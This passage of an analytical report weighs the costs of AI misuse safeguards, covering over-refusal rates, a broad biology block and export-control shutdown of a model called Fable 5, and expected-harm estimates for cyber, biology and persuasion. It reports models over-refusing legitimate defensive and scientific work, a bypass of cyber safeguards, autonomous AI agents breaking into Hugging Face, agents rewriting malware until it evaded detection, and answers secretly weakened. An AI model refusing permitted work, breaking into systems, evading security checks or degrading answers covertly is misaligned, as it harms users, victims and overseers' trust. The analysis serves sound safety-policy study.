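A thousand false positives for each harmful request stopped may still be worthwhile. If each false positive costs a user the equivalent of $1 (also an invented figure), users pay about $1,050 per harmful request stopped. That is worth paying if even one of the 95 stopped requests would have led to a successful attack, but it is wasted if all 95 came from people who would have gone no further or who found the answer elsewhere. We can't tell which is true from the number of stopped requests. A single determined attacker could have sent all 95, as well as the five that got through.

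A developer doesn't know *m* either. It can review a sample of flagged requests to estimate how many were malicious, but it has no list of the malicious requests its classifier missed.

### Who gets blocked

An average false-positive rate hides large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that when developers tested the early weapons classifiers on harmless chemistry questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the easier questions and 26% of the expert ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the early ones lacked the knowledge to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Until classifiers improve, these mistakes will most hinder experts, whose work may also be the most valuable.

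A stricter model does not always stop much more harm. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused when researchers asked them to screen toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. A planner who looked only at the toxin refusals would miss most of the difference in how much the two models hinder harmless work. A refusal also doesn't prove that a model recognised the danger.

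The best measurements of blocked work in cyber come from a US competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate requests that the teams made to AI models during the competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none about reading logs.

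Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made refusal 2.7 times as likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, against 11.6% from those who didn't mention it. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Models may have learned that attackers often pretend to have permission.

These figures need some discounting because the three models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals. They also sorted the answers by pattern matching, which can misclassify some. The study shows that safety training can seriously hinder defenders in particular tasks, but it is little evidence of how often this happens with current models.

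The unit of measurement can also make a safeguard look better or worse. A session can contain many requests, so the share of sessions with a flag can be much higher than the share of requests flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that each request has a 0.1% chance of being flagged and a session contains 50 requests. About 4.9% of sessions will then have at least one flag. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic, even though 5% is a hundred times 0.05%.

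Some false positives do more harm than others. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers weigh the defensive benefit of a type of request and how often legitimate users make it, alongside the harm it could do. Under that approach, refusing one request for help containing an attack in progress could count as more harmful than refusing hundreds of homework questions. If a weaker model answers in place of a refusal, the user loses only the difference in quality between its answer and the stronger model's. That difference may be nothing for a question about a blood test, but it could be large for a long research task.

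### Fable 5 and the biology block

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that sent almost all biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of Fable 5's class, using general reasoning, beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

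The company was open about the price. It wanted to release the model safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

The safeguards affected some users much more than the 5% average suggests. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, says Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one where the only input was "hello!". An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguard. Complaints like these show that the classifier made absurd mistakes, but not how often. Claburn asked Anthropic for a figure and did not get one. The 5% average also includes programmers and accountants whose work never involves biology, so it was of little use to a biologist.

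On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that define what it should block, and spelled out harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the mix of questions stayed the same, more than four in five of the fallbacks at launch involved questions that Anthropic later let Fable 5 answer.

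Patients, students and doctors gained most. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* confirmed that the next version would keep diverting life-science research, except for professionals with trusted access.

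Anthropic's own results suggest what those researchers were missing. Its protein designers used Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Outside laboratories tested those designs, but Anthropic chose the tasks and had a commercial interest in the results.

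Making one step ten times as fast shortens the whole process by much less. If a hypothetical drug takes ten years to reach patients, including six months for design, designing it ten times as fast saves a little over five months. That time still matters if the drug works, because a safeguard that delays the drug then leads to deaths or illness that won't appear in user complaints.

Anthropic defended the broad block by arguing that waiting for more precise safeguards would have kept the model from everyone for "weeks or months". Whether the block was too strict depends on whether delay is the right comparison, as another invented example shows. Suppose that Fable 5 is worth 100 a week more than the older model to users outside biology and 10 a week more to biology users, and that a precise classifier takes eight weeks to build.

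| Choice at launch | Gain to other users over eight weeks | Gain to biology users | Extra expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release with a broad biology block | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Release with the old, narrow block | 800 | 80 | Unknown |
| Release with a precise classifier | 800 | 80 | 0 |

The broad block gains 800 compared with holding the model back. It loses 80 compared with a precise classifier, but if Anthropic is right, nobody could have had one in June. The narrow block was available and would have been the better choice if eight weeks of extra expected harm came to less than 80. Biology users lose nothing relative to a delay, since they would have had only the older model either way.

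Anthropic's comparison is a good argument for releasing the model in June, but a weaker defence of the classifier's strictness, because almost any classifier looks good when the alternative is no model at all. Anthropic also chose the release date, had a commercial interest in an early one, and had known since at least April that it would need new safeguards before a general release. A fairer test is to compare the block with the best classifier that a company starting work in April could have finished by June. Only Anthropic can say how good that classifier would have been.

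### The export-control shutdown

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government restricted the same model far more severely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

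The government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* presents the government's case, mostly from an unnamed senior official. According to this account, the bypass gave access to the restricted model's full cyber abilities, and Anthropic did not take the government's request to fix it seriously enough. Officials had also told the company that the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

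Anthropic disputes most of this. A source close to the company told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. R Street, a think tank that criticised the order, reports Anthropic's statement that Lutnick's letter gave no specific national security reason. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

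The technical evidence that later became public mostly favours Anthropic. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same software flaws. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios much the same in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and said that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Neither source is neutral, because Anthropic wanted its product back and Stamos was campaigning for the same outcome. The government has not published evidence for the stronger claim about full cyber abilities.

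Officials also knew less on 12 June than everyone did by the end of the month. A credible company had just reported a hole in the safeguards of a very capable model, and taking it offline for a few days might have seemed a reasonable way to get time to check. That argument gets weaker with each further day of shutdown.

Stamos led an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatories by Sunday 14 June, including the chief executive of the security firm Sophos, and more than 100 by the following Tuesday, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The signatories said the order took the best models away from defenders and brought no real security benefit, because attackers could get the same abilities from other models.

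Those two claims are in tension. If other models could do what Fable 5 did, defenders could use them too, and losing Fable 5 harmed them little. The letter's argument is much stronger for Mythos 5, which gave a small group of vetted defenders abilities that public models lacked. Fable 5's classifiers already diverted most security work to Opus 4.8, so losing Fable 5 mainly hurt people who used it for other things.

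Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the best example of what defenders can gain from a stronger model. Schneier (2026) quotes its account in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Its engineers first searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security bugs. They then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities. The second search may have been more thorough or better organised, so the stronger model may not account for the whole twelvefold difference. Mozilla did this work before the shutdown and with an earlier model, so its results illustrate how much such access can help defenders but don't measure what they lost because of the order.

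The shutdown delayed defenders' searches by up to 19 days, and most of the flaws were still there to find afterwards. One way to estimate the cost of the delay is to multiply the number of flaws left open by the extra days, the daily chance that an attacker exploits each one, and the damage from an attack. With invented figures of 300 flaws and a daily chance of 1 in 100,000 per flaw, a 19-day delay adds 0.057 expected attacks. If a typical attack does $10 million of damage, the delay costs about $570,000. The cost could be a thousand times larger if attackers were finding the same flaws quickly, as Stamos feared.

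Foreign defenders may have suffered most. Peter Swire, a former adviser to two US presidents, argues that the United States harms its own security if its allies' banks and power grids lack the best defensive tools (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). Swire compares the order to US rules from the early 1990s that treated encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The government loosened many of those rules later in the decade.

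The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the disruption to programmers continued after the ban ended. In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to help users find software flaws, but not to develop ways to exploit them. This change and other improvements cut cyber interventions per session in its coding tool by about 60%. Anthropic evidently now thought part of the June restriction was stricter than necessary.

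### Do blocked users turn to open-weight models?

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring or classifiers. If strict safeguards push people towards such models, the developer loses customers and can no longer see what they are doing. Malicious users who switch also escape the safeguard, which lowers *e*, the share of the loss that the safeguard prevents.

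The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 autonomous agents, later identified as OpenAI models under test, broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked their requests, which had to include real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job they estimate would normally have taken days.

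Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a security team can't have tools that refuse to examine an attack while it is under way. But Delangue runs a business built on open models, and the company's own disclosure is more careful. It advises defenders to have their own model ready and adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Running the model in-house also kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company, which would have been a good reason to use it anyway.

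In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, though the disclosure mentions no delay. Bianco also argues that most organisations lack the expertise to change models during an attack, which seems right, but the article has no data on how often they need to. Its most useful advice is that security teams should record how often their models refuse requests.

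The evidence from biologists is thinner. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like chemical breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick, who knows the subject well, scored two open-weight models at 85% on their highest settings and Claude Opus 5 at 75%. He wrote the only question and was the only judge. The test shows that a biologist who gets a refusal may have a good alternative for a few cents, but it doesn't measure how many biologists have switched.

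A report from industry is no stronger as evidence. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Price, speed and privacy also lead people to open-weight models, and a customer who leaves for several reasons may mention only the one that annoyed them most.

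Data from routing companies could provide better evidence than anecdotes. Anthropic changed its biology classifier on 7 August, so a researcher could compare biologists' use of open-weight models in the weeks before and after, with programmers as a comparison group. If refusals had been driving biologists away, some should have come back after the change.

### Lost trust and political speech

Trust can suffer even when a safeguard affects very few requests. Fable 5 launched with a separate restriction on work to develop frontier language models, under which Anthropic deliberately weakened some answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what the user asks or admit that it won't. Within days, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible. Hidden limits damage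 trust because every user who gets a poor answer has reason to wonder whether the answer was deliberately weakened.

Even visible safeguards can confuse independent testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 passed a question to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding tool, the software recorded the switch in a separate log. Testers who didn't search the log could mistake the weaker model's answers for Fable 5's. Such mistakes make a model look less capable than it is, so forecasters who rely on the scores will underestimate the next model.

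The safeguards also caused friction over privacy. Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so that it could look for complex attacks. By September it was letting eligible customers opt out while it built a system that stores the data on the customers' own servers.

In persuasion, the legitimate work most at risk is political speech. A volunteer drafting a leaflet and an operative writing for a false persona may ask for the same paragraph. The harm comes from the false identity the operative later attaches to the text, which a classifier can't detect from the request. Because misuse is rare here, as it is in biology, a classifier strict enough to stop the operative would also stop a great many volunteers. OpenAI's limits on political campaigning would presumably restrict honest campaigns too.

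Some of this harm is hard to measure in money. A charity that can't get help with its leaflet until the week after a vote has lost its chance to reach voters in time, and a later update to the safeguard won't restore it. Errors that affect one political side more than another would be worse still. In an invented example, a classifier that wrongly blocks 2% of requests from one party's supporters and 6% from another's may have an acceptable average of 4%, but it gives the first party an advantage. A developer could test for this by sending pairs of requests that differ only in the party, candidate or position they favour, and comparing the refusals and the quality of the answers.

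## Counting the cost of being unprepared

When a safeguard is missing or late, people suffer the harm it would have prevented, which is *e* × *L* in the four-outcome table. To estimate the loss *L*, a planner has to judge how often people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

### From attempts to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues start with routes of attack, such as phishing or ransomware. The expected harm from one route in a year is *N* × *S* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *S* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the total over all routes with AI, minus the same total without it:

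added harm = Σ(*N* × *S* × *H* with AI) − Σ(*N* × *S* × *H* without AI)

AI can raise any of the three numbers. More people may try, more of them may succeed, or each success may do more damage.

The formula already includes the chance that an attack happens and works, so a planner shouldn't multiply by that chance again. Here *p* is the probability that models become capable enough for the "with AI" numbers to apply, and *L* is the added harm per year in that case, multiplied by the number of years without a safeguard.

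Suppose, to invent an example, that criminals attack clinics with ransomware and each success costs $2 million.

| Tools available to criminals | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5% | $100 million |
| Existing AI models | 1,400 | 7% | $196 million |
| Existing models and a new, unguarded one | 1,500 | 8% | $240 million |

Criminals would do $100 million of damage a year without AI. AI adds $140 million, of which $96 million comes from models they already have and $44 million from the new model. The new model's developer can prevent at most the $44 million. A classifier that prevented half of that would save $22 million a year, which is the figure to compare with the classifier's cost.

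A government that sets rules for every developer should use a larger number, because its safeguards could affect most of the $140 million, though not the harm from models that criminals have already downloaded.

A single company is right to subtract what other models can do when estimating the harm its own model adds. But if two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, since attackers could use the other. Both could then decline to act while the harm continues. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework accounts for other companies' models through the idea of "marginal risk", and that Google DeepMind says its protections will work for society only if other developers match them.

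### Cyber: a large total built on guesses

Of the three domains, cyber has costs that are easiest to estimate, because people already record losses from cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues use an early 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who put worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute's team reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of individual Americans and figures for global security spending. Their total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. By comparison, the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims never report.

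The $500 billion is harm without AI, so no safeguard on an AI model could prevent it. Anterola and colleagues then estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if it were open to the public. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 each time, which comes to $80 billion. They assume AI would add 20% more attempts, of which 12% would succeed, for another $19.2 billion. Grouping their ten routes into five gives this picture:

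| Type of attack | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and their suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole countries | $30 billion | about $0.01 billion |
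| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Most of these numbers are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say. They set the "without AI" rows to add up to $500 billion and chose the AI increases themselves. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%. Using that rate would cut the large-company row from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

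The total also depends little on how good the model is at hacking. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion, and GPT-5.5, which completed it twice in ten attempts, would add $55.9 billion. If criminals can already use GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview without safeguards would add about $12 billion, not $68 billion. A company that quoted the larger figure would overstate the value of its safeguards more than fivefold.

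The estimate covers only extra attempts, so if existing phishers also used AI and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, losses would grow by another $16 billion. It also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which would reduce losses. If better defences cancelled all the added harm in the first two rows, about $18 billion would remain.

Anterola and colleagues also guess that the added harm would be $135.8 billion if the developer released the weights, $39.3 billion with public access and safety filters, and $0.3 billion if only trusted users had access. By these figures, filters would prevent about $29 billion a year, or 42% of the harm from unfiltered public access. That estimate depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime, ranging from roughly $6 billion if the baseline is $100 billion a year to $57 billion if it is $1 trillion.

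A planner shouldn't put much weight on any of these amounts. The more modest conclusion, that unfiltered public access would add over $1 billion a year, is safer. The guesses about AI would have to be nearly 70 times too high to overturn it, or about 14 times too high with the lowest baseline.

### Biology: small probabilities of very large losses

Biology has no comparable record. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues see no way to check *N*, *S* or *H* against events. Planners therefore have to rely on expert judgement, and a wrong estimate can go uncorrected indefinitely.

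The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. A few other AI capabilities had a similar effect on the estimate.

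The rise alone adds (1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year. The true figure would be higher, because an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count. This figure is also an average, since almost every year would have no such deaths and a rare year would have 100,000 or more.

The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards in place. That difference amounts to at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year and reverses 89% of the increase. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% close together, but they belong to different scenarios, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of safeguards.

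The safeguards were also a package in which AI companies would keep the weights of their best models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. No single developer can do all of that, so the 89% is weak evidence about *e* for one company's classifier.

The 1.5% is hard to interpret. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers meant that the risk was already 1.5%. Yet long after o3 had passed the test, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median of 0.2%, having seen the results of the Active Site laboratory trial. The two surveys asked different people and defined the event a little differently, but the gap suggests that experts may find a test result more alarming when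 they imagine it in advance than when it has happened and beginners still struggle in the laboratory.

A second approach builds the risk up from its parts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of those would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. Righetti then supposes that AI coaching lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus like influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Under that assumption, the number of people able to make such a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000.

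| Source | Yearly risk without the AI capability | Yearly risk with it | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | at least 1,200 |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Median of Righetti's 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6,000 |

Righetti's estimate of added deaths is ten times the survey's minimum, mainly because Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. At that rate, the survey's 1,200 deaths come to about $10 billion. The uncertainty is far wider than the gap between the two estimates. With AI coaching, Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

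A large gain in knowledge may add little harm because an attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In a hypothetical attack where planning succeeds half the time and each of three practical stages succeeds 10% of the time, the overall chance is 0.05%. Perfect planning only doubles that to 0.1%. If AI also raised the chance at one practical stage from 10% to 40%, the overall chance would reach 0.4%. Anterola and colleagues therefore advise watching the practical stages most closely, and they warn that automated laboratories and better design tools are already weakening the barriers at those stages.

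Experts agree more on whether AI raises the risk of bioweapons than on how much. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

### Persuasion: no agreed unit of harm

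In persuasion, *N* could be the number of conversations and *S* the share that change someone's mind, but there is no accepted value for *H*. Unlike a stolen dollar, which is always a loss, a changed vote is a harm only if deception changed it, since honest campaigns also try to change votes.

The harm also doesn't grow steadily with each voter persuaded. Suppose a candidate leads by 10,000 votes. An operation that makes 4,000 supporters switch sides cuts the lead to 2,000 but doesn't change the winner. One that makes 5,001 switch does. A planner can handle this by estimating the chance that an operation tips the result, but then has to decide how much harm is done if the wrong candidate wins. Supporters of the two candidates will not agree on that, and a government that makes the decision is judging how harmful its own defeat would be.

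Researchers have tried several substitutes for a direct measure of loss, including shifts in opinion, the share of misinformation made by AI, and scores in simulated campaigns. Each measures something real, but none gives a loss that a planner could compare with the cost of a safeguard.

Another option is to put every kind of harm on one scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. The top rating, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. The experts rated false information among the five most severe risks.

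Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. Even the two countable harms differ greatly in monetary value. At Righetti's value of about $8 million per death, a million deaths would be worth about $8 trillion, 80 times the financial threshold. The ratings show what worries experts, but a planner can't convert them into *L*.

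The cost of fraud is easier to count than that of other harmful persuasion, because victims lose money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese company that used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to over 4,700 personas that the company advertised as human. An investigator could add up what those people paid, but the same number of conversations about an election would leave no payments to add up.

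### Losses that teach and losses that come all at once

Two threats with the same expected harm can call for very different amounts of caution. Suppose one is 1,000 cyberattacks a year costing $10 million each, and the other is a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic costing $1 trillion. Both have an expected cost of $10 billion a year.

An unprepared government would soon notice the cyberattacks. If it took three months to recognise the problem and nine more to respond, it would lose about $10 billion over that year, but it would also learn a lot about how the attackers worked. It would get no such warning of the epidemic. There is a 90% chance that ten years would pass without one, but if one did happen, the whole loss would come at once.

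A government would learn little about the size of the risk from ten years without an epidemic. The chance of such a decade is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if the yearly risk is five times higher, at 1.5%.

The contrast between cyber and biology is real but has exceptions. Some cyber losses are permanent. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. An attack on a power grid could also cause sudden, enormous damage. In biology, investigators can learn from failed plots and small outbreaks. Persuasion has elements of both. Voters can usually reverse an election result a few years later, unless the winner uses the time in office to prevent it.

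### What documented misuse shows

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and is strongest on cyber. In November 2025 the company described a suspected state-backed campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026 it had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated.

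In one case, a group whose activities match those of Russian state hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it got through. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in around 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

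These losses are real, but the report can't show how much of the damage AI caused. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals stole data on a large scale before they had AI. The company judges that lone operators are running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, and Anthropic can see the attackers' instructions, but nobody knows what the same people would have managed with another model.

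The five biology cases are harder to interpret.

| Work in question | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked all the related requests. The platform's developer sent blocked questions to another company's model and was back within days of a ban |
| Research on adapting bird flu to mammals | A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker Claude models, which gave mostly clerical help |
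| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour, and the classifier did not step in |
| Collection and redesign of venom toxins, with medical aims | Mostly unblocked |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly unblocked, though the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm, and all of the work could have had legitimate uses. It says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. The cases show, however, that researchers linked to states that concern Anthropic want its models and will disguise their identities and locations to get them. They also suggest that the classifier works on the narrow set of topics it covers, since the bird flu researcher had to use weaker models. The classifier let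 the toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep beginners away from known weapons.

The published estimates of *L* may leave out an important route of attack. Righetti's model covers lone attackers, and much of the survey asked about AI helping non-experts, but the people in Anthropic's cases were trained scientists, several of them with state support. If such groups are the more serious danger, a safeguard aimed at beginners would do little to stop them.

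The report also doesn't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases and can describe only what it detected. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company, which sells trusted-access programmes, concludes that advanced biology belongs in them. The evidence supports that view, but other researchers can't check the evidence because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

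Only one case of misuse, in which someone copied a model's abilities by training on its answers, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the models' cyber safeguards. Attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough, or have misused the stronger ones without being caught.

One case from outside the three domains shows how little a late response can achieve. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the system because it runs on local models.

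### What lateness costs when nobody attacks

A developer whose safeguards are late can lose out even if the threat never arrives, because it may have to release the model with a crude safeguard or hold it back. The bottom-right cell of the four-outcome table shows no loss for an unprepared decision-maker, so it understates the loss to a cautious company.

Anthropic hurriedly put a broad biology block on Fable 5 because a more precise classifier wasn't ready. Although the block looks like over-preparation, it shows that some of the burden of strict safeguards comes from starting late. The June export controls added a different burden, because customers couldn't tell how long the controls would last. On the seventh day, the newsletter writer thezvi estimated in *AI #173* that the shutdown had a slightly less than even chance of ending by 1 July. Businesses that relied on the model therefore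 had to prepare for either outcome.

The other possibility is holding a model back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In the earlier invented example, Fable 5 was worth 110 a week more to users than the older model. If a developer delays a model like that for six weeks to get its filters ready, users lose 660, whether or not anyone would have misused it. Spending an extra 100 to have the filters ready on time would have been well worth it.

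Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, separate from the pause on releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay's main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. These purposes are only partly related to misuse. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

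People disagree about how much such a delay matters. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Both could be right, since a company can fall behind its competitors while the field barely slows down.

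Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem worried. A day's share price is weak evidence of what a delay costs the company, and it doesn't include the loss to people who would have used the model in the meantime.

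## Setting the probability at which a safeguard is worth having

A council faces a small version of this decision when it considers gritting its roads on a cold afternoon. Gritting costs money whether or not ice forms, but accidents on an untreated icy road cost far more. The council can't be sure of ice, but a forecaster can give it a probability. Meteorologists have had a rule for deciding whether to act on such a probability since the 1920s, when Anders Ångström wrote about the effectiveness of weather warnings. The same rule works for misuse safeguards, as long as someone can at least roughly estimate *p*, *C*, *L* and *e*.

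### The cost-loss rule

Richardson derives the rule from long-run averages in *Predictability and economic value*. Assuming that gritting prevents the whole loss, a council that grits on every night when the chance of ice is *p* pays *C* each time. If it never grits on those nights, it loses *L* on a share *p* of them, an average of *pL* per night. Gritting is cheaper if *C* is less than *pL*, so the council should grit when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

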